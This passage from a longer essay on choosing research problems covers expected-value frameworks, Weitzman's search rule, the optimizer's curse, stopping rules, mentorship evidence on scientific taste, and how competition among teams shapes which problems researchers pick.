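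His rule fails when returns to effort increase. If two problems each need five years of work before they yield anything, a researcher who splits five years between them gets nothing from either.

Peirce gave cost so much weight because ideas are plentiful and testing them is expensive. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) quote him to this effect in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*. By Peirce's rule, projects that AI makes much cheaper should move up the list. But Ting and colleagues worry that researchers who have never spelled out their criteria will drift towards whatever AI makes easy without asking whether it is important.

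### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Few people can say what the next month of work on a problem would add. Effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, breaks that quantity into three parts. The careers organisation behind 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls them scale, solvability and neglectedness. With researchers as the resource, the formula is

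good done / extra researcher = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in researchers) × (% increase in researchers / extra researcher).

"% of problem solved" appears once above a line and once below, as does "% increase in researchers", so both cancel.

Suppose 50 people work on a problem worth 1,000 units, and doubling their number would solve 10% of it. Solving 1% of the problem is worth 10 units. Each 1% increase in researchers solves about 0.1% of the problem. One more researcher is a 2% increase, so that person adds about 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2 units.

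80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, in which two extra points mean ten times as much, so people can add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. It puts little trust in the totals and considers the choice between two problems fairly close if they differ by three points or fewer, even though three points correspond to a 32-fold difference in value.

The main objection to multiplying the scores is that people cannot judge the three factors separately. Estimating how much of a problem would be solved by doubling the effort requires knowing what the present researchers are doing. Someone who knows that could estimate directly what one more person would add. Anyone else will score each factor by impression and is likely to count the same fact twice. For example, a problem with few researchers gets a high score for neglectedness, then another for solvability because no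 one seems to have taken the easy steps yet. If that second impression triples the solvability score, the product is three times too high.

Neglect can also be a sign that a problem is hard to solve. Ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health in some way, according to 80,000 Hours. Very few institutes study how to prevent it, partly because many scientists think it is very hard to prevent.

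The product also depends on where people draw the boundary of a problem. Malaria looks more promising than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of it. But widening the boundary can also raise the product. Suppose a campaign to vaccinate 100 people redefines its problem to include 100,000 more in a war zone whom nobody can reach. The problem becomes about a thousand times more important and stays almost as neglected. If the scorer assumes that tractability can fall at most a hundredfold, the campaign looks ten times better, even though the money would still go to the same 100 people.

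Defenders of the formula reply that three small questions are easier to answer and check than one large one. This is reasonable when comparing two problems of similar breadth, such as malaria and diabetes, but much less so when comparing a disease with a branch of mathematics.

### When nobody knows how hard a problem is

Researchers often cannot tell whether a problem needs ten years of work or a thousand. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) gives a formula, close to the three-factor product, for estimating the value of work on such problems.

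Let D be the amount of work at which the problem gives way, so that less than D achieves nothing and D solves it completely. Cotton-Barratt assumed that D is *log-uniform* between a lower limit a and an upper limit b, which means that it is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 years as between 10 and 100. The logarithm of D is then equally likely to fall anywhere between ln a and ln b. The chance that z years are enough is the share of that interval lying below ln z:

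P(D ≤ z) = (ln z − ln a) / (ln b − ln a) = ln(z/a) / ln(b/a).

Every doubling of z adds the same amount, ln 2 / ln(b/a), to the chance of success. If the limits are 1 year and 1,000 years, each doubling adds 10 percentage points. To find what the next year adds, differentiate with respect to z. Since the derivative of ln z is 1/z, the answer is

1 / (z × ln(b/a)).

If solving the problem is worth V, the expected value of the next year of work is V × 1/ln(b/a) × 1/z, where z is the number of years of work already done. The three factors correspond to importance, tractability and neglectedness. Value is inversely proportional to the work already done, so if two problems are equally tractable, one that is five times as important but has had ten times as much work is half as good a choice for the next researcher.

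These forecasts are made before anyone starts. If z years have passed without a solution, the smaller values of D are ruled out, and the chance for the next year becomes 1/(z × ln(b/z)). The long shot in the table fits this model with limits of 1 and 1,000 years, which give a 10% chance of success in the first two years. If the work keeps failing, the chance for each further two years is 11%, then 7%, then 6%. After eight years of failure, two more years would have an expected payoff of about 1.8 units, slightly less than their cost.

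Because the model assumes that b years are certainly enough, it has the odd implication that someone who has failed for nearly that long should expect success very soon. Cotton-Barratt also considered a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. The chance of success in the next year is then α/z, where α is a constant, and each doubling of the work has the same chance of succeeding. Both versions assume that the problem is solvable. If that is in doubt, each serious failure is a reason to lower the estimate further.

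Together, this result and Peirce's rule imply that a field should divide its work among problems in proportion to their importance, if the problems have equally wide ranges of possible difficulty. That division makes their marginal values, V/z, equal. A problem ten times as important as another should get ten times as much work, but not all of it. Cotton-Barratt conjectured that dividing effort this way is best for people who know how much each solution would be worth but not how hard it would be to find.

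Entire fields may show logarithmic returns too. Cotton-Barratt imagined a field whose problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with benefits unrelated to difficulty. Such a field has about as many problems that take 10 to 100 years as problems that take 1 to 10, but the harder group needs ten times as much work for the same total benefit. The pattern is roughly the same whether researchers start with the easiest problems, start with the best value, or work on all of them at once. In one calculation with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, researchers divided their effort equally among those still unsolved. The marginal return after 1,000 units of work was about a quarter of the return after 200, compared with a fifth if returns were exactly logarithmic.

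The argument does not cover fields in which one discovery outweighs everything else, because progress comes in a jump. It also does not cover problems about which people know more than the model assumes. A reader's comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a COVID-19 vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on one when the disease appeared. Even so, raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, since neither sum could have supplied billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference.

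The post uses logarithmic returns to argue that tractability varies less than people suppose. If a typical problem has a 10% chance of being solved when effort doubles, one that is ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, to reach the same chance. According to the post, most solvable problems are easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable than the typical one would be nearly certain to be solved with a single doubling, and such problems are rare. Most problems therefore fall within a hundredfold range of tractability.

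If this is right, large differences in importance should usually decide the choice. But the post makes an exception for problems with no plan of attack, and quotes Hamming on teleportation. That exception covers many of the most important problems in basic research, and researchers will find it hard to judge whether a problem has a plan of attack.

### When only the best result counts

The values of separate results cannot always be added together. For example, a factory that develops two processes for making the same chemical will use only the better one. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found the best order in which to try such options. He described them as closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a fee for opening it. The searcher, Pandora, opens as many as she likes, one at a time, and keeps only the best prize.

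Weitzman gave each box a *reservation price*, the sure payoff at which Pandora would be indifferent between stopping and opening that box. Call it r, and suppose the box holds a prize x with probability p and otherwise nothing, and costs c to open. If she stops, she gets r. If she opens it, she pays c, then gets x with probability p or falls back on r. She is indifferent when

r = −c + p·x + (1 − p)·r,

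and solving for r gives

r = x − c/p.

She should open the boxes in descending order of reservation price, and stop once she holds a prize worth more than the reservation price of every closed box.

| Problem | Expected payoff | Expected payoff per year | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2.9 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| Safe | 9.0 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Ambitious | 10.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| Long shot | 4.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
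| Thankless | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

A different problem ranks first in each of the three columns. Weitzman's rule puts the long shot first, even though its expected payoff after subtracting two years of work is only 2 units, compared with 7 for the safe problem.

Comparing only the long shot and the safe problem shows why. If the researcher starts with the long shot, she has a 10% chance of getting 40 and stopping there. Otherwise she goes on to the safe problem, which is worth 7 after its cost. This plan is worth −2 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 7 = 8.3. If she starts with the safe problem, she tries the long shot whether or not she succeeds, because even a success gives her only 10, which is less than the long shot's reservation price of 20. That plan is worth 8.1.

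She gets the same best result in either order. The difference of 0.2 comes from the 10% chance of saving the two years that the safe problem takes. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains the order in terms of information. Success with the long shot would let her stop, while nothing she learns from the safe problem would change her next step.

Weitzman's own example is less intuitive. One technology costs 15 to develop, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. The other costs 20, takes two periods and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. The first is cheaper, faster and less risky, and has a higher average saving. With interest at 10% per period, developing only the first is worth 55.5, against 19.7 for only the second. Yet when either can be followed by the other, starting with the second is worth 56.3, against 55.9 for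 starting with the first.

The gain from the right order is under 1% in his example and about 2.5% in the pair above, but it can be larger with more options. With all five problems, the researcher's plan is worth 11.3 if she follows Weitzman's rule, and 9.7 if she takes them in order of expected payoff per year and stops when continuing is no longer worthwhile.

The rule also helps with choosing among several approaches to one problem. Solving the problem is worth the same whichever approach succeeds, so it is best to start with the one that has the highest chance of success per unit of time or money. An approach with a 30% chance that takes one year should come before one with a 50% chance that takes two.

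When costs are low, the rule favours problems with large payoffs. As c shrinks, x − c/p approaches x, so the chance of success has less effect on the order. If all five problems cost a tenth as much, the thankless one would move ahead of the quick one, because its payoff is larger. Someone who can test ideas at almost no cost should start with the one that would be worth most if it worked.

Weitzman listed many conditions that his rule requires and that real research often doesn't meet. Pandora cannot open two boxes at once, give up halfway, or learn about one box from another. She must also have time to open as many as she wants. If she can open only one, she loses the advantage of being able to go on after a failure, and the safe problem is the better choice, at 7 units. This is a different reason for Alon's advice to beginners. A student with time for one project should not copy the head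 of a laboratory who can fail and try again.

Other changes to the conditions also matter. If a project yields some benefit while the search continues, it may be worth starting with a cheap, modest one. If the boxes are related, Pandora should plausibly begin with one that gives her information about the others. Doval (2017) showed in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* that both the order and the stopping rule can change if the searcher may take a box without looking inside, as a laboratory does when it adopts a method it hasn't tested. Weitzman himself thought that something like his rule belonged in any good search, though he admitted that this might be wishful thinking.

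### Choosing by noisy estimates

All these calculations treat the estimates as correct. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when estimates contain errors, choosing the project with the highest estimate tends to select one that was overestimated, even if no single estimate is biased. Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and each is estimated with an error that has a standard deviation of one and is as likely to be too high as too low. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that project should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With ten projects, the expected disappointment is 1.54.

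The disappointment is smaller when the projects' true values are far apart, because the project chosen is then usually the best one. Smith and Winkler corrected their simulated figures showing this effect in 2007, but the effect remained.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler proposed moving each estimate towards the value expected before it was made, and moving the least reliable estimates furthest. They called this "disciplined skepticism". Suppose problems in a field yield 2 units a year on average, and a researcher estimates 4.5 for a familiar kind of project and 8 for an unfamiliar one. If she gives the first estimate a weight of 80% and the average 20%, the estimate falls to 4. If the second estimate deserves a weight of only 25%, it falls to 3.5, and the unfamiliar project is no longer the better choice.

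The correction can be large. In the earlier model of taste, where r was the correlation between a researcher's ratings and the logarithm of true value, a rating should get a weight of r² on the logarithmic scale. A problem that looks ten times as valuable as a typical one should then count as only about 1.2 times as valuable if r = 0.3, and about three times if r = 0.7. Given corrections of this size, it seems reasonable for 80,000 Hours to treat a 32-fold difference as a close call.

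Weitzman's rule is especially sensitive to errors in the estimated chance of success, because it divides by that chance. If the long shot's true chance is 5% instead of 10%, its reservation price falls from 20 to zero and it moves from first place to last, yet hardly anyone can tell those two chances apart in basic research. Lowering the safe problem's chance from 90% to 80% reduces its reservation price only from 7.8 to 7.5.

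### Whether anyone can calculate what is worth pursuing

In 1977 the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from *pursuing* it, which means working on it before there is enough evidence to accept it. If scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, no new theory would get the work it needs to become as well supported. Scientists can therefore be rational in pursuing a theory they think is probably false. The long shot in the table is a problem of this kind.

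King (2025), in *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models*, describes two views of how to decide what deserves pursuit. Nyrup (2015) called it "essentially, a decision-theoretic problem", in which scientists try to get the most knowledge from their resources. Duerr and Fischer (2025) proposed weighing an idea's cognitive benefits against its costs without a formal calculus. King finds their approach more promising. He grants that a decision-theoretic model can show how different considerations affect a decision, but he objects that nobody can put real values into it, and that how one arrives at those values is what most philosophers want to understand.

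King's example is particle physics. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN found the Higgs boson in 2012 but no clear sign of physics beyond the current theory, and a collider with much higher energies might not run until the 2070s. King argues that physicists now have good reason to work on models they would once have thought ugly for being complicated, narrow or made to fit a particular purpose. He considers such models worth pursuing if they are radically new or if physicists can test them with existing machines.

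Half of this example fits Nyrup's view quite well. When the next collider is fifty years away, a model that only that collider can test has almost no chance of success within a working life, and any of the rules above would rank it lower. Novelty is harder to put into a formula, since the benefit of a new way of thinking may come from problems that nobody has yet posed. But informal weighing has a weakness too. King complains that another philosopher's list of reasons for pursuing a hypothesis is so long and permissive that it "can hardly be wrong". A researcher using such a list would seldom find a reason to drop anything.

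A calculation can be useful even when nobody knows the numbers, because it can replace a hard question with an easier one. If only the best result counts, the researcher should try the long shot before the safe problem whenever 40 − 2/p is greater than 7.8, where p is the long shot's chance of success. This is true when p is above about 6%, so she doesn't need to know whether it is 10% or 30%. She can ask colleagues whether they would put it as low as 6%, and why.

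## Testing a choice, giving it up, and learning to choose

In Uri Alon's laboratory at the Weizmann Institute, new students and postdoctoral researchers are not allowed to commit to a problem for their first three months. They read, talk to people and plan instead, even if they are eager to start. Then the laboratory celebrates and the research begins. Alon argued that projects take years even if they look doable in months, so each week spent choosing can save months or years later. He admitted that people may be unable to wait if they have a grant deadline coming up or no say in what they work on.

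Waiting can also improve an idea. Chris Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, quotes the software designer Andy Matuschak, who catches himself rushing to carry out an idea as soon as it seems tractable. If he thinks about it for longer, he often finds a deeper version.

But a newcomer who only reads and plans may learn little about what is feasible. Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, has seen people try to pick the perfect problem before they have done any research in the area. He suggests they help with someone else's project, which teaches them a lot without committing them to anything. *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* describes a similar mistake, in which a new researcher reads a few papers that friends are excited about, forms an ambitious hypothesis and works on it for a long time without testing it. Alon's three months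 would probably work better if they included some small experiments, as long as nobody treats them as a commitment.

### Fischbach and Walsh's method

The Stanford bioengineer Michael Fischbach and his late mentor, Christopher Walsh, developed a course that teaches students to choose problems slowly. Fischbach published the method in the journal *Cell* in 2024 and outlined it in Stanford News' *How to pick*. He argues that people rush the choice and should spend months on it. Students begin by writing down ideas in response to prompts, such as how to improve an existing process. They then compare several ideas before adopting one. Fischbach calls this "dating" ideas in *Michael Fischbach and the scientific decision tree*, an episode of Yanai and Lercher's podcast, Night Science.

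For each serious candidate, the researcher lists the assumptions that have to hold and how likely each one is to fail. The list shows where an early experiment could settle whether to go on. Fischbach advises against looking for a project without risks, because he thinks nothing worth doing is sure to succeed. He also thinks researchers who know their risks well are more likely to persuade others to accept those risks.

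Next, the researcher decides which features of the project to fix and which to let float. Fischbach's example is someone interested in both artificial intelligence and climate change who assumes that the project must combine them. AI may be the wrong tool for the climate problem they care about. Keeping the problem fixed and letting the method float leaves more ways to succeed. If five methods each have an independent 20% chance of working, a researcher willing to try them all has a 67% chance of solving the problem, compared with 20% for someone who insists on one method. The researcher could instead fix the method and let the problem float, but fixing both at the start removes most of the project's flexibility.

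Fischbach has never seen a project go exactly to plan. He therefore treats a plan as a decision tree that branches wherever a result could force a change. Researchers should spend about 90% of their time doing the work and 10%, or half a day in a five-day week, stepping back to revise the plan. When an experiment goes badly, Fischbach wants researchers to study the failure closely, because it shows where the idea is weak and often contains a clue to the solution.

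The evidence that the method works is thin. Fischbach reports that his students value the slower process, partly because they have seen haste harm graduate projects. Anthropic's *How to use the Scientific Problem Selection Skill with Claude* presents the method as instructions for an AI model, so other people evidently find it useful. But neither source compares the projects of people who used the method with those of similar people who didn't.

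### Which part to do first

The order in which a researcher does the parts of a project determines how soon they find out if it was a bad choice. Many people do the easy parts first because it feels like progress. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Jacob Steinhardt (2018) describes doing this himself. He would finish everything easy, hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part, and have to throw away the whole plan, including the work he had already done.

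Steinhardt's remedy is to start with the task most likely to reveal failure per unit of time. Suppose a machine-learning researcher has to clean a large dataset and get a new training method to work. Cleaning takes eight weeks and has a 10% chance of failing. Testing the method on a small existing dataset takes two weeks and has a 40% chance of failing. The project needs both to succeed, so the researcher stops as soon as either fails.

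If she cleans the data first, she spends eight weeks on that and has a 90% chance of going on to the two-week test, for an average of 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 9.8 weeks. If she tests the method first, she spends an average of 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8 weeks.

| Order | Average time spent | Average time lost to failure | Chance that both parts work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | 9.8 weeks | 4.4 weeks | 54% |
| Method first | 6.8 weeks | 1.4 weeks | 54% |

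The time lost is the time she works on a project that fails. If she starts with the data, she has a 10% chance of losing eight weeks and a 36% chance of losing all ten, which averages 4.4 weeks. If she starts with the method, she has a 40% chance of losing two weeks and a 6% chance of losing ten. If she took on one such project after another until one worked, she would need about 18 weeks on average starting with the data and 13 starting with the method.

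In general, if part A takes time a and fails with probability f, and part B takes time b and fails with probability g, then A should come first when

f/a > g/b.

Factory inspectors use the same arithmetic. Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar (2004) studied the cheapest order for a series of tests on a manufactured item when inspectors stop at the first test it fails. When every part has to work, the searcher looks for a failure that lets her stop, rather than for one good prize as in Weitzman's boxes.

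"Do the hardest part first" is a rough version of this rule and is sometimes wrong. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard task takes four hours and has a 40% chance. Starting with the easy task is slightly better, because failing at it saves the four hours the hard task would take, while failing at the hard task saves only 30 minutes. If the hard task took two hours, it should come first.

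This calculation assumes that failure becomes apparent only at the end of a task. If failure can instead appear at any moment, at a constant rate, Steinhardt uses −ln(p)/T, where p is the task's chance of success and T is its length. The easy task then has a failure rate of 0.21 per hour and the hard one 0.23, so the hard one should come first after all. These rates are so close that choosing the wrong order would waste very little time. In the dataset example, however, the shorter task is also the riskier one, so testing the method first is clearly better under either assumption.

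Finding a quick test of each task is often better than reordering the tasks. Instead of cleaning the whole dataset, the researcher could download a few thousand examples and read some of them. Steinhardt also recommends building a prototype that takes a shortcut in one difficult component, for instance by using information that the finished system will not have. If the prototype still performs badly, nobody needs to build the real component. In mathematics, a search for counterexamples can rule out a planned step before anyone spends months trying to prove it.

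Steinhardt says that he made little progress for over a year before he worked this way, and that afterwards he finished a project every four months on average, though he says other changes also contributed. He estimates that ordering tasks by failure rate improves efficiency by a factor of two or three, a larger gain than in the dataset example, but he has only his own experience to support this. His probabilities are guesses too, and he sorts tasks into broad classes of likelihood because finer estimates would be pointless.

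### When to give up

A researcher can decide in advance which result would make her stop, and by what date. Fischbach calls such tests "killer experiments". Setting the condition early matters because almost any disappointing result has an innocent explanation, and someone who has spent a year on the project has good reason to want to find one.

A useful sign has to be likely if the project is sound and unlikely if it is not. Suppose a researcher thinks her idea has a 50% chance of being right, and a pilot experiment would show an effect 90% of the time if it is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. If the pilot shows no effect, the chance that she is right falls to 11%. A cruder pilot might show an effect 60% of the time if the idea is right and 50% if it is wrong. A negative result would then lower the chance only to 44%, and stopping on that evidence would be little better than stopping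 at random.

Many problems offer no decisive experiment, only months without an answer. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that her approach can solve a problem, and that if it can, each month of work has a 10% chance of succeeding. She values the solution at 25 months of her ordinary output. Let q be her current estimate that the approach can work. Another month is worthwhile as long as

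0.1 × 25 × q > 1,

which means as long as q is above 40%. Each month without success lowers q, and it reaches 40% after 17 months.

She therefore stops when there is still a 40% chance that the approach would eventually work. Someone else's later success with it would not show that she was wrong to stop. Stories about scientists who gave up just before the breakthrough are weak evidence for persistence, because sensible stopping rules regularly produce such cases.

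The limit is much later for a slow problem. If success in any one month is a quarter as likely but worth four times as much, the researcher should again stop when q reaches 40%, but that now takes 71 months, or nearly six years. After 17 months, q would still be 72%. Anyone who applies the timetable of ordinary projects to a slow and important problem, such as the one Wiles spent seven years on, will quit too soon.

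People also quit too soon because they read too much into a single failure. Steinhardt points out that a researcher who says "I tried X and it didn't work" has usually tried one version of X out of perhaps a thousand. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one of ten equally promising versions will work. One failed version lowers that to 47%. Finding out why it failed can be far more informative, because the reason may apply to the other nine. Steinhardt once spent months on different approaches to a problem before he saw that they were all failing for the same reason, though he had all the data he needed within a couple of weeks. He does not treat discouragement as a reason to stop. When he feels pessimistic about an approach, he tries to show that it cannot work, and if he can't, he often becomes more optimistic.

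The opposite error is to continue because of *sunk costs*, the time and money a researcher has already spent and cannot get back. Olah thinks many researchers start on a problem more by circumstance than by choice and then find it hard to leave. He suggests that every year or two they set aside a week or two to list the most promising alternatives and ask what they would work on if they were starting from scratch. This would take 1% to 4% of their working time.

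A fresh decision about whether to continue a project should take into account the progress already made. If a project takes three years and will yield 6 units of value when finished, it offers 2 units per year of work at the start. With six months left, it offers 12 units per year of remaining work. Few new projects can match that, so finishing is usually right, provided that the six-month estimate is realistic. A researcher who has been making the same estimate for two years should doubt it. Leaving also has disadvantages, particularly for a scientist who moves far from earlier work.

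A researcher who gives up a problem may still be able to use some of the work. Alon calls the stage when experiments stop working and every assumption seems wrong "the cloud". A researcher who set out from question A towards answer B may then notice another problem, C, in the material at hand. If C is more interesting and more feasible than B, Alon would switch to C. He thinks that supervisors who expect a straight line from A to B treat this wandering as a failure, which makes it harder for students to notice C.

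A researcher can also return to an abandoned problem later. Nicholas Carlini, in *my research logfile*, describes keeping a file of research ideas, because an idea that would have been insane five years ago may become a good one when new techniques arrive. Hamming's list of problems awaiting an attack serves a similar purpose. Such a file is most useful if it also records why the researcher stopped, because a new technique would have to overcome that obstacle.

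### What laureates learned from their masters

In the 1960s the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed American Nobel laureates, and Robert Merton drew on her interviews in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). Almost all the laureates stressed finding problems as well as solving them. They were convinced that taste in picking problems of fundamental importance mattered most in their work, and they typically said they had acquired it during their training. One recalled learning in a European laboratory that an unimportant experiment was just as hard as an important one, and often harder.

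The laureates also described doing routine work while they waited for an important problem, confident that one would come along and that they would recognise it. Merton thought they had learned to wait partly by watching their masters succeed after long delays, and that lectures would have taught this less effectively.

Of 55 American laureates, 34 had worked as young scientists under other Nobel Prize winners. This does not show that the masters taught them to choose problems, because good students and good masters look for each other. Merton reports that six leading universities awarded 22% of American doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but 69% of those that went to future laureates. A graduate of one of the six was therefore about eight times as likely as other graduates to win the prize. Some of that difference may come from better teaching, and some from the six attracting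 the best applicants.

*Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* reports Zuckerman's finding that most laureates had also been quite selective about whom they worked with. They had usually joined a future laureate before either of them won. Picking an outstanding scientist before the prize committee does is a good choice made under uncertainty, so these students may have arrived with much of the judgement they later credited to their masters.

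### Comparing similar mentors

The best way to separate the effects of teaching and selection would be to assign students to mentors at random, but universities cannot reasonably do that. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, approximated this using the records of 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched each scientist who would later win a prize with others in the same discipline who had similar citations, publications, numbers of students and university rank up to the year of the prize. They reasoned that because the future winners' records did not yet stand out, these scientists should have attracted students of about the same ability as the others did.

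Before adjustment, students of future prizewinners were about five times as likely as other students to win a prize. After Ma and colleagues controlled for the students' citations, collaborators and other differences, the students of future prizewinners were still about twice as likely to win a prize and 1.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences.

Some checks support the matching. The two groups of students got first jobs at universities of similar rank, and a smaller sample showed no difference in IQ. For the first ten years after graduation, the students of future prizewinners had weaker records than the others, with 28 citations a year against 37, but they later overtook them. They might have learned to choose important problems that take longer to pay off. But students who already preferred slow, ambitious problems may have sought out mentors who worked that way,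 and matching the mentors' publication records cannot rule that out. Ma and colleagues also did not measure problem selection. They suggested that mentors pass on tacit knowledge, including how to choose problems, frame questions, answer reviewers and present results with style.

Protégés did best when they studied different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. Any judgement they learned from their mentors seems to have been useful in other subjects. Part of this pattern may be a result of success rather than a cause of it, because scientists with long careers have more time to move to new topics, and their early papers with a mentor become a smaller share of the total.

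Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, seem to contradict this. They studied 18,856 life scientists, most connected with neuroscience, who had had both a graduate and a postdoctoral mentor. Trainees did better if their own work resembled that of both mentors and the two mentors' work differed. The postdoctoral mentor mattered more. However, they looked at papers from before the end of training, and counted trainees as successful if they went on to train at least one researcher themselves, which 60% did not. Combining what two different mentors know may help a young scientist get a permanent post, while independence may matter more for winning prizes later. Neither finding shows whether the successful scientists had chosen better problems.

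### Learning from scarce feedback

Taste is hard to acquire without a good mentor because researchers get little feedback on it. Olah notes that testing an idea properly often takes months, so a researcher finds out how good only a handful of ideas are each year. The results are also noisy. If someone's ratings of problems have a correlation of 0.3 with the logarithm of their value, it takes about 43 finished projects to be reasonably confident that the correlation is above zero. At two projects a year, that takes more than twenty years, and most scientists never get enough results of their own to find out whether they have good taste.

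Researchers get feedback on single experiments much sooner than on their choice of problem, so it is normal for newcomers to feel that they choose experiments well but problems badly. It makes sense for them to rely on other people for the choice of problem while they learn.

Olah's exercises are ways to get feedback on many more ideas, at the price of making it less reliable.

- Write a list of research ideas, ask a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements.
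- When other people try an idea you have had, compare their results with what you expected.
- Ask researchers how they pick problems and what larger picture guides them.
- Read the history of science, and consider why some people pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored.
- Ask where your own community's taste has been wrong, and state the best case for a neighbouring school that disagrees with it.

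Watching other people try your ideas is probably the most valuable exercise, because the feedback comes from actual results rather than someone's opinion. A researcher who had recorded hundreds of ideas and saw three tested every month would collect 43 results in a little over a year. These tests are not entirely fair, since other people may carry out an idea badly and rarely publish their failures.

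Mentors' ratings arrive sooner, and students learn more from them if they predict each rating before hearing it. A wrong prediction points to a consideration they missed. They can do the same with a published paper by guessing its results before reading them. But someone who learns only from a mentor's ratings cannot develop better taste than the mentor. If the mentor's ratings correlate with value at 0.3, and the student's ratings correlate with the mentor's at 0.8, the student's ratings correlate with value at about 0.24.

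Some researchers advise against listening to mentors at all. Christian Szegedy, a machine-learning researcher whom Olah quotes, said that most of his errors came from heeding the criticism of mentors he respected, and that most of his best work was on ideas everyone had called useless or uninteresting. Olah sees much truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are seldom quoted. He also suspects that many doctoral students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start. He calls his exercises a rough note and himself "hardly an expert", and says only that the exercises seem to have helped him and occasionally someone he mentored.

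Teachers have good general reasons to expect that practice would help. ASEE Prism's *We're Teaching Problem-Solving All Wrong* argues that students become expert at making decisions by practising with careful feedback. It says undergraduate engineers get very little such practice because textbook problems come with the goal and the relevant concepts already chosen. This is evidence of a gap in teaching, but it does not show that filling the gap would produce researchers who choose more valuable problems.

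Showing that directly would take a large, long trial. Suppose a course raised the correlation between students' ratings and value from 0.3 to 0.4, each student picked the highest-rated of ten problems, and the logarithm of value had a standard deviation of 1.5. A randomised trial with one project per student would need about 600 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and it would have to follow them until the projects had succeeded or failed. It would be much easier to have students rate a hundred old proposals before and after the course, when only the teacher knows the outcomes. This would measure only their ability to rank other people's ideas, but it could give each student more feedback in a week than most researchers get in a career.

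## How other researchers' choices change the best choice

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) cites an older survey in which nearly two thirds of scientists said a rival had published their result before them at least once. Most rules for choosing a problem, except those that count neglectedness, don't account for other people working on it. But the best problem for a researcher with no rivals can be a poor choice for the third team to take it up.

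### What the third team adds

Suppose solving a problem is worth 100 points to science and earns the first team to solve it 100 points of credit. Each team that works on it has an independent 30% chance of success. Two teams both fail 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so at least one succeeds 51% of the time. With three teams, that chance rises to 66%.

| Teams on the problem | Chance that someone solves it | Points the last team adds for science | Credit each team expects |
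|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 51% | 21 | 26 |
| 3 | 66% | 15 | 22 |
| 4 | 76% | 10 | 19 |
| 5 | 83% | 7 | 17 |

The third team adds 15 points but expects 22 points of credit, because it is as likely as either of the others to finish first. About 7 of its 22 points come from cases where another team would have solved the problem anyway.

Now suppose the third team could instead work alone on an equally important problem, with an 18% chance of solving it. Science would gain 18 points instead of 15, but the team would expect less credit, so a team that wants credit chooses the popular problem. A fourth team would do the same, and only the fifth would go elsewhere. If there are five teams and plenty of problems like this that no one is working on, science does best when two teams work on the popular problem and the other three each work alone on a different one, for a total of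 105 points. When the teams seek credit, four work on the popular problem and one works elsewhere, for a total of 94.

Crowding does more harm when everyone relies on the same method. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the method can work at all, and that if it can, each team has a 60% chance of success. One team alone has a 30% chance. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 42% with two teams and 47% with three, so the third adds less than 5 percentage points. A third team with an unrelated method and its own 30% chance would add 17. So before giving up on a crowded problem, a researcher should ask whether she would be using the same method as the others.

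### How ambition can spread scientists out

Wanting credit can also draw scientists away from a crowd. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) considered how a community should divide its work between rival theories. *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* quotes his example from chemistry. Chemists once thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston, until Antoine Lavoisier argued that burning things combine with oxygen. Kitcher imagined the decisive evidence arriving at noon on 23 April 1787, and every rational chemist changing sides shortly afterwards. Each would have been right to believe the better-supported theory, but the community would have been unwise to stop all work on the other one.

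Suppose there are ten chemists, and the evidence gives one theory a 60% chance of being right and its rival 40%. If a theory is right, each chemist working on it has a 30% chance of proving it. If all ten work on the favourite, the chance that someone proves the right theory is 58%. If six work on the favourite and four on its rival, the chance is 83%, the highest for any split.

Chemists who want to be first will come close to that division without anyone directing them. When all ten work on the favourite, each has about a 6% chance of winning the credit, and the first to switch to the rival would have a 12% chance. They keep switching until seven work on the favourite and three on the rival, which gives the community an 81% chance of success. Kitcher's general point was that as more people join a theory, its chance of success grows but each person's share of the credit shrinks, which can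 give some researchers a reason to work on a weaker theory.

The comparison with truth-seekers assumes that they always work on the theory they believe. If Laudan was right that a scientist can pursue a theory without accepting it, they don't have to.

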